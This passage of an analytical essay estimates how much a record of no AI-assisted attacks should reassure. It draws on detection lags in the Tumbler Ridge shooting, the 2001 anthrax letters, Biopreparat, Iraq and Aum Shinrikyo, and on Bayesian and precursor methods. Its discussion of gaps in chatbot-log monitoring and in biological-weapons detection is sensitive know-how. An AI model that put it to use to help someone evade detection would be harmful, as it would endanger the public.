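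Assuming an exponential distribution also overstates the record's value, because it makes very short lags the most common, while real plots have to pass through several stages. If the 24-month average were split into two stages, each with an exponentially distributed length averaging 12 months, the 18-month record would be worth 3.4 months, and if every plot took exactly 24 months, the record would be worth nothing.

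But AI might shorten the lag. If good advice cut the average project from two years to six months, the 18-month record would count as 12.3 months of evidence instead of 5.3. So the more someone expects AI to speed up preparation, the more a record without attacks should reassure them. Plots that police discover during acquisition also lower the average lag, because they are shorter than plots that end in an attack.

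### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call this problem reporting delay. The count of new cases for the latest week is almost always too low, because some patients haven't seen a doctor yet and some laboratories haven't sent in their results. If past experience suggests that only 40 percent of a week's cases are reported by the following Monday, an epidemiologist who has 80 reports can estimate that there were 200 cases. With AIDS, which typically appears years after infection, researchers worked backwards from diagnoses to estimate how many people already had the virus.

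This correction doesn't work on a count of zero, because zero divided by 40 percent is still zero. The analyst has to correct the exposure instead, as in the formula above.

The lag for attacks is also much harder to estimate. Epidemiologists can learn reporting delays from thousands of completed cases, but there are only a handful of relevant attacks, and the known ones are biased toward short lags. Any AI-assisted plot from the chatbot era that is publicly known by now must have had a lag of four years or less. Plots with longer lags are still missing, so an average from the known cases will be too short.

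### Tumbler Ridge: noticed in June, known to police in February

The clearest timeline for a case involving a chatbot comes from a shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people at home and at a school, then died by suicide. The attack fell short of a ten-death threshold.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the account for rule violations and possible referral to the police, and banned it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that they saw no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity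 raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to do so.

OpenAI's rule for referring users to police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it did not set the bar lower because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge whether staff applied the rule sensibly, because OpenAI has not published the conversations.

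The attacker soon moved to a second account and kept using it until February, as Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports from parts of the chat history. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. (An earlier Mother Jones article on the conversations did not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out.)

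OpenAI saw a warning sign eight months before the attack, but the police learned of it only afterwards. ChatGPT's role became public within ten days of the attack because the attacker's identity was known and OpenAI contacted the RCMP itself. After an anonymous biological attack, the company would have no name to search for.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the June account. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. The minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" earlier, probably before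 the shooting. If so, reviewing previously banned accounts under the new criteria might have led OpenAI to refer this one before the attack, but she mentions no such review.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia has since sued the company, and in November the province's departing attorney general asked the incoming government to continue the case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). OpenAI is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

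Nobody knows whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and other people had also missed warning signs or kept quiet about them. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an alleged co-conspirator, who has pleaded not guilty. Defence lawyers say, in a filing quoted in Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun*, that the attacker had shared violent fantasies with other people as well as with ChatGPT, and that none of those people told the police. The criminal complaint against the alleged co-conspirator doesn't mention ChatGPT, just as the official statement on the Indian ricin charges left out AI.

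### The anthrax letters: weeks to recognise, years to trace

Authorities recognised the 2001 anthrax letters within weeks but took years to find a culprit. The dates below come from *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) and the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

| Date | Event | Time since first postmark |
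|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2001 | Postmark on the first letters | 0 |
| 22 September | First known patient falls ill | 4 days |
| 1 October | Nine people are ill, none with a diagnosis of anthrax | 13 days |
| 4 October | Officials announce a case in Florida | 16 days |
| 9 October | Postmark on letters to two senators | 21 days |
| 12 October | FBI recovers a threatening letter sent to NBC News | 24 days |
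| 2007 | Investigators trace the spores to one flask | About 6 years |
| February 2010 | Justice Department publishes its case against Bruce Ivins | Over 8 years |

Doctors diagnosed anthrax much faster once they knew to look for it. The median time from first symptoms to a laboratory diagnosis was 17 days for the first nine patients in Jernigan and colleagues' list and six days for the 13 who fell ill later. The later diagnoses were also faster because most of those patients had inhaled the spores, which causes a more severe illness than a skin infection.

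A single case could take weeks to identify. Two New Jersey postal workers fell ill in late September 2001, eight and nine days after the anthrax letters went through the mail. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* dates the first identification of any case in that area to 18 October.

The Florida announcement didn't stop the attacker, who posted the letters to the senators at least two days later. One letter passed through a Washington sorting centre on 12 October, and the first of the centre's workers entered hospital a week later, according to *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*. Two employees of the centre died within the next three days, although health officials were already looking for anthrax in the capital.

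The attacker also made the attack easier to recognize. The letters to the media contained a threat and told the reader to take penicillin, and the letters to the senators named anthrax. Someone who wanted the outbreak to seem natural would not have included a note.

Finding the sender took much longer because investigators first had to develop genetic tests. They scrutinised more than 1,000 people. One scientist, Steven Hatfill, became publicly known as a person of interest in 2002, but the genetic work later excluded him. Investigators eventually traced the spores to a flask maintained by Ivins, an army scientist. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

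A scientific review panel, however, found too little scientific evidence that the spores came from Ivins's laboratory, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *2001 anthrax attacks*. The FBI responded that its case had never relied on science alone. If Ivins had consulted a chatbot, the conversations would have been about six years old by the time investigators identified the flask.

### The salad bars: a year as an ordinary outbreak

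In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. *Bioweapon.AI* reports that 751 people fell ill and 45 of them were hospitalized. It was the largest bioterrorist attack in American history, but any count of attacks that requires a minimum number of deaths would omit it because nobody died.

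Doctors quickly identified the disease, and health officials investigated the outbreak. Because salmonella is a common cause of food poisoning, the officials blamed restaurant workers who had handled food while infected. They held this view for about a year, until the movement's leader publicly accused former aides of serious crimes, including poisonings, in September 1985. Investigators then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory.

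Officials therefore did not recognise the deliberate cause until about 12 months after people fell ill, and the group had spent time preparing before that. An official who counted biological attacks in the summer of 1985 would have reported none for the previous year. The delay ended because of a quarrel inside the group, and surveillance cannot depend on such quarrels happening.

### Poisons that act in minutes and infections that spread

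Chemical attacks usually leave much less time between release and recognition. A nerve agent can make people collapse within minutes, and many other chemicals act within hours. In Tokyo in 1995, release, illness and recognition all happened in one morning. The delay before a chemical plot comes to light is therefore mostly preparation time, and once the attack takes place, the absence of known attacks ends at once.

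Infectious agents take longer to cause symptoms. In six postal workers whose exposure Jernigan and colleagues could date, symptoms of inhaled anthrax appeared four to six days later. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a late diagnosis in 2001 endangered the patient and anyone exposed to the same letters but didn't start a chain of infections.

A contagious disease, unlike anthrax, would keep spreading from person to person until someone noticed it. Suppose that ten people catch a virus from a deliberate release and that the number of infections doubles every four days. After 16 days, the time between the first postmark and the Florida announcement, 160 people would have caught it. After 27 days, the time the first anthrax patient waited for a diagnosis, almost 1,100 would have. Some of them might have travelled by then, and investigators would have to trace several generations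 of infection to find the first ten.

### What disease surveillance can shorten

Disease surveillance helps only after release, once people are infected or ill. It can also require a lot of work for each real case. After the anthrax letters, hospitals in parts of New Jersey, Delaware and Pennsylvania reported on 240,160 visits over eight weeks (Tan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2002, *Surveillance for Anthrax Cases Associated with Contaminated Letters*). The reports included 464 possible cases of inhaled anthrax, or about one for every 520 visits, and staff followed up 214 of them. Jernigan and colleagues list nobody in those three states who fell ill after the surveillance began.

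Those 464 reports were therefore probably all false alarms, but the search was still useful because it suggested that the outbreak in the area had ended. A change in the reporting criteria also cut the number of possible inhalational cases reported from 18 a day to three. This kind of system works best when officials already know which disease to look for, which they don't in the first weeks of an unknown outbreak.

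Metagenomic sequencing could help with that. A normal laboratory test looks for a particular organism. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as a patient's blood or a city's wastewater, and a computer compares them with known organisms. It can find a pathogen that no doctor thought to test for. It can also detect a new one if enough of its genetic code resembles something known or if an unfamiliar sequence becomes steadily more common.

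How early wastewater sequencing detects a virus depends on how many genetic fragments the laboratory reads. Suppose that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one in ten million fragments in the wastewater comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads 100 million fragments would expect to see ten from the virus. If only one person in 100,000 were infected, it would expect 0.1, and would usually see none. Reading ten times as many fragments would let it find the virus at a tenth of the prevalence. If infections double every four days, it would find the virus about 13 days earlier, which could save many lives.

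Sequencing can also speed up the forensic work. In October 2001, Los Alamos National Laboratory began checking the material from the anthrax letters for signs of genetic engineering, and it issued its final report the following May, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). A modern laboratory can read a bacterium's whole genome in days. But to trace the spores, the FBI also had to collect more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from 20 laboratories for comparison, and faster sequencing would not have shortened that step.

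Sequencing would miss some attacks altogether, because a chemical has no genetic material and a purified toxin may contain hardly any. If an attacker used a common natural strain, as the Rajneeshees did, sequencing could show that people who ate at different restaurants had the same infection, but not that someone had spread it on purpose. Sequencing also gives no warning during planning, acquisition or production, which can take up most of the lag.

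Better surveillance therefore changes the statistical argument very little. Shortening a mean lag of 24 months by 13 days raises the value of an 18-month quiet record from 5.3 months to 5.4.

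## Secret weapons programmes and how they came to light

A plot by one person is hard to notice because there is little to see, but large programmes can stay hidden too. The Soviet Union concealed the scale of a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for four years from inspectors who could enter any building in the country. A Japanese cult sprayed what it hoped were biological weapons around Tokyo, and the police found out only after it had killed people with nerve gas. In each case, outsiders had seen signs of the programme, and someone had offered an innocent explanation for them.

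### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a programme that dated from the 1920s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), this was by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme ever, and it continued into at least the 1990s.

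Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, a network of some 50 nominally civilian institutes, factories and workshops that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974. Wright's Guardian obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) puts its staff at several thousand scientists and technicians, while other estimates reach 50,000 people in all roles. The Federation of American Scientists counts between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens among them.

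Perhaps 15 percent of Biopreparat's work was civilian, and managers told local people that it did nothing else. They told many of the staff that the secret part was defensive, which the treaty allows. At one virus institute with 4,200 employees, about 30 reportedly had clearance to know that the work was for weapons. An employee could therefore have sincerely told a foreign visitor that the institute had nothing to do with weapons.

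In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after spores escaped from a military laboratory. The secret police seized doctors' records and told the doctors to keep quiet, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first public report to October, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt mentioned a germ accident but gave no details. At that point the CIA thought it had too little evidence to blame a weapons facility.

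As more reports appeared, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The United States had held this evidence for months, but nobody had known what to look for.

Soviet officials said people had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. US intelligence rejected the explanation, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, had doubts about the American account. Most of it was second-hand, and an American professor who spoke Russian and was living in Sverdlovsk at the time said he had seen nothing unusual.

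The professor's account was almost no evidence for or against an escape of spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) later showed that most of the victims lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Someone who spent his time elsewhere would probably have noticed nothing in either case.

In the 1980s the US government accused Soviet allies in Southeast Asia of using a toxin known as "yellow rain". Investigators, some of them working with Meselson, eventually found the claim unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the Sverdlovsk accusation, since the same agencies were behind both claims. In 1988 he called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the next year he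 told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed a Soviet biological weapons programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Biopreparat had by then existed for about 16 years. The two governments protested privately in 1990 and sent a team to some of the sites in January 1991, where their hosts continued to lie. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and supplied much more detail.

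Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George Bush in February 1992 that a military accident had caused it. Meselson then led a team to the city, where they saw autopsy slides showing signs of inhaled anthrax, mapped where the victims had been and compared the map with wind records. Fifteen years after the outbreak, he concluded that the spores had come from the military site. But he thought that no more than a gram had escaped, while US defence intelligence had estimated as much as ten kilograms. The difference mattered because a tiny release could have come from permitted defensive research.

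### The purchases Iraq could not explain

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq did so. In May 1992, and again in March 1995, Iraq declared that its biological work had been a small defensive project with ten staff from 1985 to 1990.

The inspectors did not believe this, although they had found no biological weapons. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (June 1995), they reported that Iraq had obtained, or tried to obtain, everything it needed to produce biological agents. Iraq could not show that it had used all of this for legitimate purposes. Other governments had supplied documents about the purchases, so the inspectors could compare sellers' records with Iraq's account. They concluded there was a high risk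 that Iraq had used at least some of the material for weapons. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* dates the confrontation over this evidence to early 1995.

Iraq's admissions came in stages, which the inspectors set out in a later *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995):

| Date in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Iraq admits an offensive biological programme but denies putting agents into weapons |
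| 4 August | It repeats the denial in a formal declaration |
| 7 August | General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws the declaration and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| 20 August | Inspectors take possession of a large cache of documents |

In July, five weeks before Kamel defected, the inspectors' work forced Iraq to admit that the programme existed. His defection, which people often credit with exposing the programme, then led Iraq to admit how far the programme had gone. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding the truth from their own government. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* describes the documents as hidden on a chicken farm, "ostensibly" by him.

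According to Iraq's revised account, the government decided in 1974 to acquire biological weapons. An early effort failed, and the programme restarted in 1985 with a staff of ten. Iraq's false declarations had used this true 1985 figure as if the programme had not grown since. Iraq filled the bombs and warheads in December 1990 and deployed them at four locations during the Gulf War. The programme was discovered about ten years after the 1985 restart.

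This happened during an unusually thorough search. By October 1995 the inspectors had flown more than 850 aerial missions over Iraq. In the previous six months they had made over 20 inspections of Al Hakam, the main production plant, where they also had cameras. UN officials told the Middle East Policy Council that they had always been suspicious of the plant. But the cameras could not show that it had made anthrax in 1989 and 1990, because they were not installed until later in the 1990s.

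The inspectors also overestimated how much they knew about Iraq's chemical weapons. In June 1995 they said they were confident that they had "a good overall picture" of Iraq's past chemical capabilities. By October they knew that Iraq had misled them about the nerve agent VX, and they were asking for a new declaration.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the untested samples

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to biological weapons after his followers won very few votes in the 1990 parliamentary election. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, members then drove trucks near two US naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid that they hoped contained a deadly toxin. The authorities noticed nothing. The spray harmed no one, most likely because the group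 had never obtained the right bacteria.

That autumn police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, but did not discover that the group had a weapons programme and was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume the biological work until 1992.

When Aum released anthrax from its Tokyo rooftop in 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a strange residue. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* adds that some pets and birds died. Police took samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Analysts then found that the anthrax closely matched a vaccine strain, which explains why nobody fell ill. An earlier test would have exposed the programme while it was still failing.

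The group had more success with chemicals. On 27 June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land case against the group. Seven people died at the time and hundreds were injured. Police identified sarin within about a week, but they suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who kept chemicals at home. Kono had reported the attack, and his wife was among the victims.

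People living near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes that summer, and later in the year police found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there. A national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. The police were wary of acting against a registered religious group, but eventually planned a raid for 22 March. Aum attacked the Tokyo subway two days before the raid, apparently to disrupt the investigation. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's injury count in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

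Even after the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, the Japanese authorities took much less interest in Aum Shinrikyo's biological work than in its chemical work, because the biological work had not hurt anyone. Bleek believes that key members first gave a detailed account of it in the interviews used in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), about 20 years after the cult sent out trucks to spray biological agents.

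### What it takes to expose a programme

| Programme | Signs that outsiders had | Innocent explanation | What exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Anthrax deaths, émigré reports, satellite images | Tainted meat | Defectors, after an accident had raised suspicion | About 16 years |
| Iraq, from 1985 | Unexplained purchases | Defensive research, civilian use | Inspectors, then a defection | About 10 years |
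| Aum Shinrikyo | Smells, residue, arrests, sarin at Matsumoto | Neighbourhood nuisance, a man with chemicals at home | An attack | About 5 years |

Each route to exposure depends on something that some programmes lack. Outsiders can see an accident only if it involves a large enough amount of dangerous material or a very unlucky leak. Aum had several accidents, including one in which a member reportedly fell into a tank and nearly drowned, but its material was harmless, so nobody developed symptoms that might have puzzled a doctor.

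Defection requires people who know enough to be worth listening to. Suppose that 300 people understand the true purpose of a state programme, and that each has a one in 5,000 chance of defecting in any year. The expected number of defectors over 15 years is

300 × 15 / 5,000 = 0.9,

and the chance of having none is exp(−0.9), or about 41 percent. If the state tells only 30 people, the chance of having none rises to 91 percent, even if thousands of others work in the same buildings. Biopreparat's rules about who could know what were therefore probably more important than the fences around its institutes.

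Inspection requires legal access, and access on the scale that UNSCOM had is rare. UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced it, warned that the power to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for future inspections, because it followed from Iraq's defeat in a war. Even with that access, inspectors needed the records of the foreign companies that had sold to Iraq, which Iraq could not change, because it could control what they saw at its own sites.

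### When finding nothing counted as proof

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. By then the American and British governments were convinced that Iraq had kept or rebuilt its banned weapons. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published in October 2002, described Saddam Hussein as intent on acquiring nuclear weapons and said that Iraq was working on unmanned aircraft that could deliver biological agents. The inspectors found no stockpiles when they returned, but many officials saw this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

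The memory of 1995 helped make that belief persuasive. Iraq had lied for four years, and inspectors had watched a weapons plant without being able to prove what it was. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 instead of handing them over. It kept poor records of this and falsified some of them. For example, it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when the true number was 83, to conceal that it had been making its own engines. After that, no one could match what Iraq had once owned with what it had destroyed.

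Two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, inspectors compiled UNMOVIC's 173-page *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). The unresolved issues were gaps in Iraq's accounts, which could easily be mistaken for weapons. The gaps would have appeared whether Iraq had hidden weapons or had destroyed them without keeping proper records, so they were weak evidence for either explanation.

Kamel had told UN officials that the weapons were gone. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records a meeting of about three hours with him in Amman on 22 August 1995, at which he said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical ones. His claim deserved serious attention because his departure had prompted the most important admissions of the decade, though he also had reasons to make himself look useful.

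Other defectors were much less reliable. An Iraqi codenamed Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted he had made it up. Bergen blames the war on the false claims of "dodgy defectors" and the faulty assumptions of American policymakers.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) searched the country on behalf of the American-led coalition and found no stockpiles. It found activities suggesting that Iraq hoped to resume biological weapons work one day, but no direct evidence that Iraq had produced anthrax after 1991. openDemocracy noted that the group had also found undeclared laboratories, so Iraq had not been entirely honest even then. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had put the lack of evidence down to Iraqi deception when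 it should have made them question their assumptions.

Soviet officials had made a similar claim about the United States, which gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme, but never showed them any evidence. It is unclear whether the KGB believed this, but the claim gave the scientists a reason to continue their own work.

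### How much a failed search should count

Let s be the probability that a search would produce apparent evidence of a programme if the programme existed, and f the probability that it would do so if there were none. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing, comparing a programme with no programme, is

(1 − s)/(1 − f).

If s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the ratio is about 0.11, so a failed search cuts the odds of a programme to a ninth of what they were. If s is only 0.2 and f is unchanged, the ratio is 0.89 and a failed search barely changes the odds. The professor's failure to notice anything unusual in Sverdlovsk that spring was similarly weak evidence, because s was hardly above f.

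The ratio can exceed 1 only if f is larger than s, which would mean that a country without weapons was more likely to produce evidence of them than a country with weapons. That is implausible for any competent search. So even if Iraq had been perfect at concealment, finding nothing would have left the odds that it had weapons unchanged, not raised them. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told reporters in 2002 that the absence of evidence was not evidence of absence, but this is true only when the search had no chance of succeeding.

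The mistake can also take a subtler form. Suppose an analyst in 2002 considered three possibilities: a large stockpile, a small research effort, or no programme. Suppose also that a search had a 90 percent chance of finding the stockpile but only a 20 percent chance of finding the research effort. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores false alarms.

| Possibility | Before the search | Chance of finding nothing | After finding nothing |
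|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 20% | 100% | 41% |
| Large stockpile | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Small research effort | 30% | 80% | 49% |

The failed search makes a small, well-hidden programme more likely than before, so an analyst who says "they must be hiding it" is partly right. But the probability that any programme exists has fallen from 80 to 59 percent, and the stockpile that would justify a war is now unlikely. The mistake is to assume that a programme as large as first feared could be hidden as well as a much smaller one.

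The Project on Defense Alternatives argues that more than 2,000 inspections in Iraq since 1991 had found no hidden stores of weapons, and that this should have raised confidence that no large ones existed. If each inspection had just a one in 1,000 chance of finding a hidden store, and the chances were independent, 2,000 inspections would have had an 86 percent chance of finding it. The chances were not independent, because a store in a place that no one suspected could have escaped every inspection. Inspections before 1998 also could not have found anything made during the four years when the inspectors were away. The argument is still good for large stockpiles, because they need buildings, guards and transport, which the United States was also looking for with aircraft and satellites.

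False alarms also affect how much a positive report should count. A defector's report multiplies the odds that a programme exists by s/f, where s and f are now the chances of such a report with and without a programme. Pasechnik had directed an institute, and few people would have told his story if it were false, so f was low. By 2002 many Iraqi exiles wanted the government overthrown, and Western agencies were eager for witnesses, so f was much higher and each new story should have counted for less.

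### Does the comparison carry over to AI misuse?

A state programme can build its own laboratories, punish people who talk and refuse visas to foreigners, which a person with a chatbot cannot do. But many of these advantages help hide traces that a lone person would never leave. A person working alone has no colleague who might defect, no factory for a satellite to photograph and perhaps no purchase large enough for a supplier to remember. In the defection example, a group of three working for two years would have about a one in 830 chance of a member defecting to the authorities. Friends and relatives may still notice something, as they did in Tumbler Ridge, but they would not necessarily call the police.

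An attack would still expose a lone user. An accident that put him in hospital might too, though doctors might mistake it for an ordinary poisoning. The major new source of evidence is the chatbot log. UNSCOM had spent about $100 million on operations by the end of 1995, not counting aircraft and staff lent by governments, but it never had a dated record of what Iraq's scientists asked one another. An AI provider may have almost exactly that kind of record for a person who plans with its chatbot. When the log exists and someone reads it, s could be much higher for a lone user than it ever was for Biopreparat.

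Chat logs may be especially useful for detecting people who struggle to make weapons. Aum's members made repeated mistakes for years, and a similar group today would probably describe its failures to a chatbot and ask what had gone wrong, giving the provider many chances to notice.

The provider also sees only part of what a user does. The inspectors in Iraq succeeded because they could check Iraq's account of what it had done with its purchases against independent records of what companies had sold it. An AI provider that sees a suspicious question usually can't find out whether the user has bought laboratory equipment, and a supplier that sees a strange order can't find out what the buyer has asked a chatbot. Matching the two sets of records could be far more informative than either alone, but it would mean sharing information about a great many innocent people.

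Biopreparat is a much closer comparison if the user works for a state. Its staff often did work that also had a civilian purpose, and most had been given a cover story they could repeat honestly. A provider reading their conversations would have seen something like Anthropic's five cases, in which working scientists asked for help with research that could serve civilian purposes or weapons development. In 1979, a search of every conversation at that virus institute might have found 30 people who knew the truth, and they would have been the most careful about what they typed. Finding no sign of weapons work in the logs is therefore much weaker evidence about state scientists than about careless lone users.

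### The programmes that nobody has found

Any list of secret programmes includes only those that someone eventually exposed, so the delays of 5, 10 and 16 years are probably too short to be typical, as with the lags of known plots. The list also can't show what fraction of programmes are discovered, because it leaves out any that are still secret.

Ecologists have a partial solution to a similar problem. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that intelligence agencies had found eight secret programmes and defectors had independently revealed six, with four on both lists. The estimated total would be

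8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Ten programmes would be known, so about two would still be hidden. A researcher could try the same calculation on AI misuse by comparing the people providers flagged with the people police arrested for other reasons.

The method assumes that a programme's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. In practice, badly run programmes tend to appear on both lists and well-run ones on neither, so the estimate would be too low. The historical lists are also very short, and they overlap because one discovery leads to another. Sverdlovsk prompted Western agencies to ask about Soviet laboratories, and Pasechnik's answers shaped the questions they put to Alibek.

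## What foiled plots and smaller attacks say about larger ones

Failed plots and small attacks are much more common than secret weapons programmes, and a growing number of them involve chatbots. A precursor is an event that completes some but not all of the steps towards a catastrophe. If analysts knew how often precursors turn into catastrophes, they could estimate the risk of a large attack without waiting for one. Nuclear regulators have used this method for more than 40 years, but it depends on conditions that terrorist plots mostly do not meet.

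### How nuclear regulators count partial failures

Reactor cores almost never melt, so regulators can learn little from counting meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts partial failures as well. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, on advice a review group had given the year before.

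The NRC analyses events that require a plant's defences to work, such as a storm that cuts off outside power, and hidden faults, such as a backup pump that was broken for a month but never needed. In both cases, analysts enter the actual failures into a risk model of the plant. For an event like the storm, they calculate the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. For a hidden fault, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Either counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

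Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. If the emergency generators fail to start one time in 50, and the operators then fail to cool the core by other means one time in 100, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/100, or 1 in 5,000. The analyst does the same for every precursor and adds up the results:

expected catastrophes = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that precursor i would have ended in catastrophe. If ten years of operation produced three precursors with probabilities of 0.0002, 0.001 and 0.00003, the sum would be 0.00123, or about one accident in 8,100 years. The analyst gets this estimate without seeing a single accident.

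The sum is valid only if the analyst knows which defences were left and how often each one fails, including the chance that one cause disables several at once. Every route to catastrophe must also pass through a precursor that someone reports, or the sum will be too low. Two reports of the same chain of events must be counted only once. Each precursor must also be a step towards the catastrophe in question, so a fire in a nuclear plant's staff canteen would not count towards the risk of a meltdown.

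Nuclear plants come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Their operators have to report failures to the NRC, and engineers have decades of data on pumps and generators. Most reports turn out not to matter. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 reports for 2024. NRC staff dropped 141 of them at the first screening and analysed the other 24.

A few events usually account for most of the sum. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 and found 262 precursors. Only 26 had a conditional probability above 1 in 1,000, and three were above 1 in 10. If every precursor had the lowest value in its bracket, the sum would be 0.36, with 84 percent coming from the three most serious events and 4 percent from the 236 mildest.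 An analyst applying the method to terrorism should therefore focus less on the number of plots than on the few that came closest to a catastrophe.

### Bombings and shootings with a chatbot

In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, thought terrorists might get only incremental gains from generative AI. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports that he called its usefulness for attack planning an "open question". Hall had also written that he knew of only one case worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning with a user. That user, Jaswant Singh Chail, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) points out that this is no longer the only case, and lists later ones in Singapore, Israel and the United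 States.

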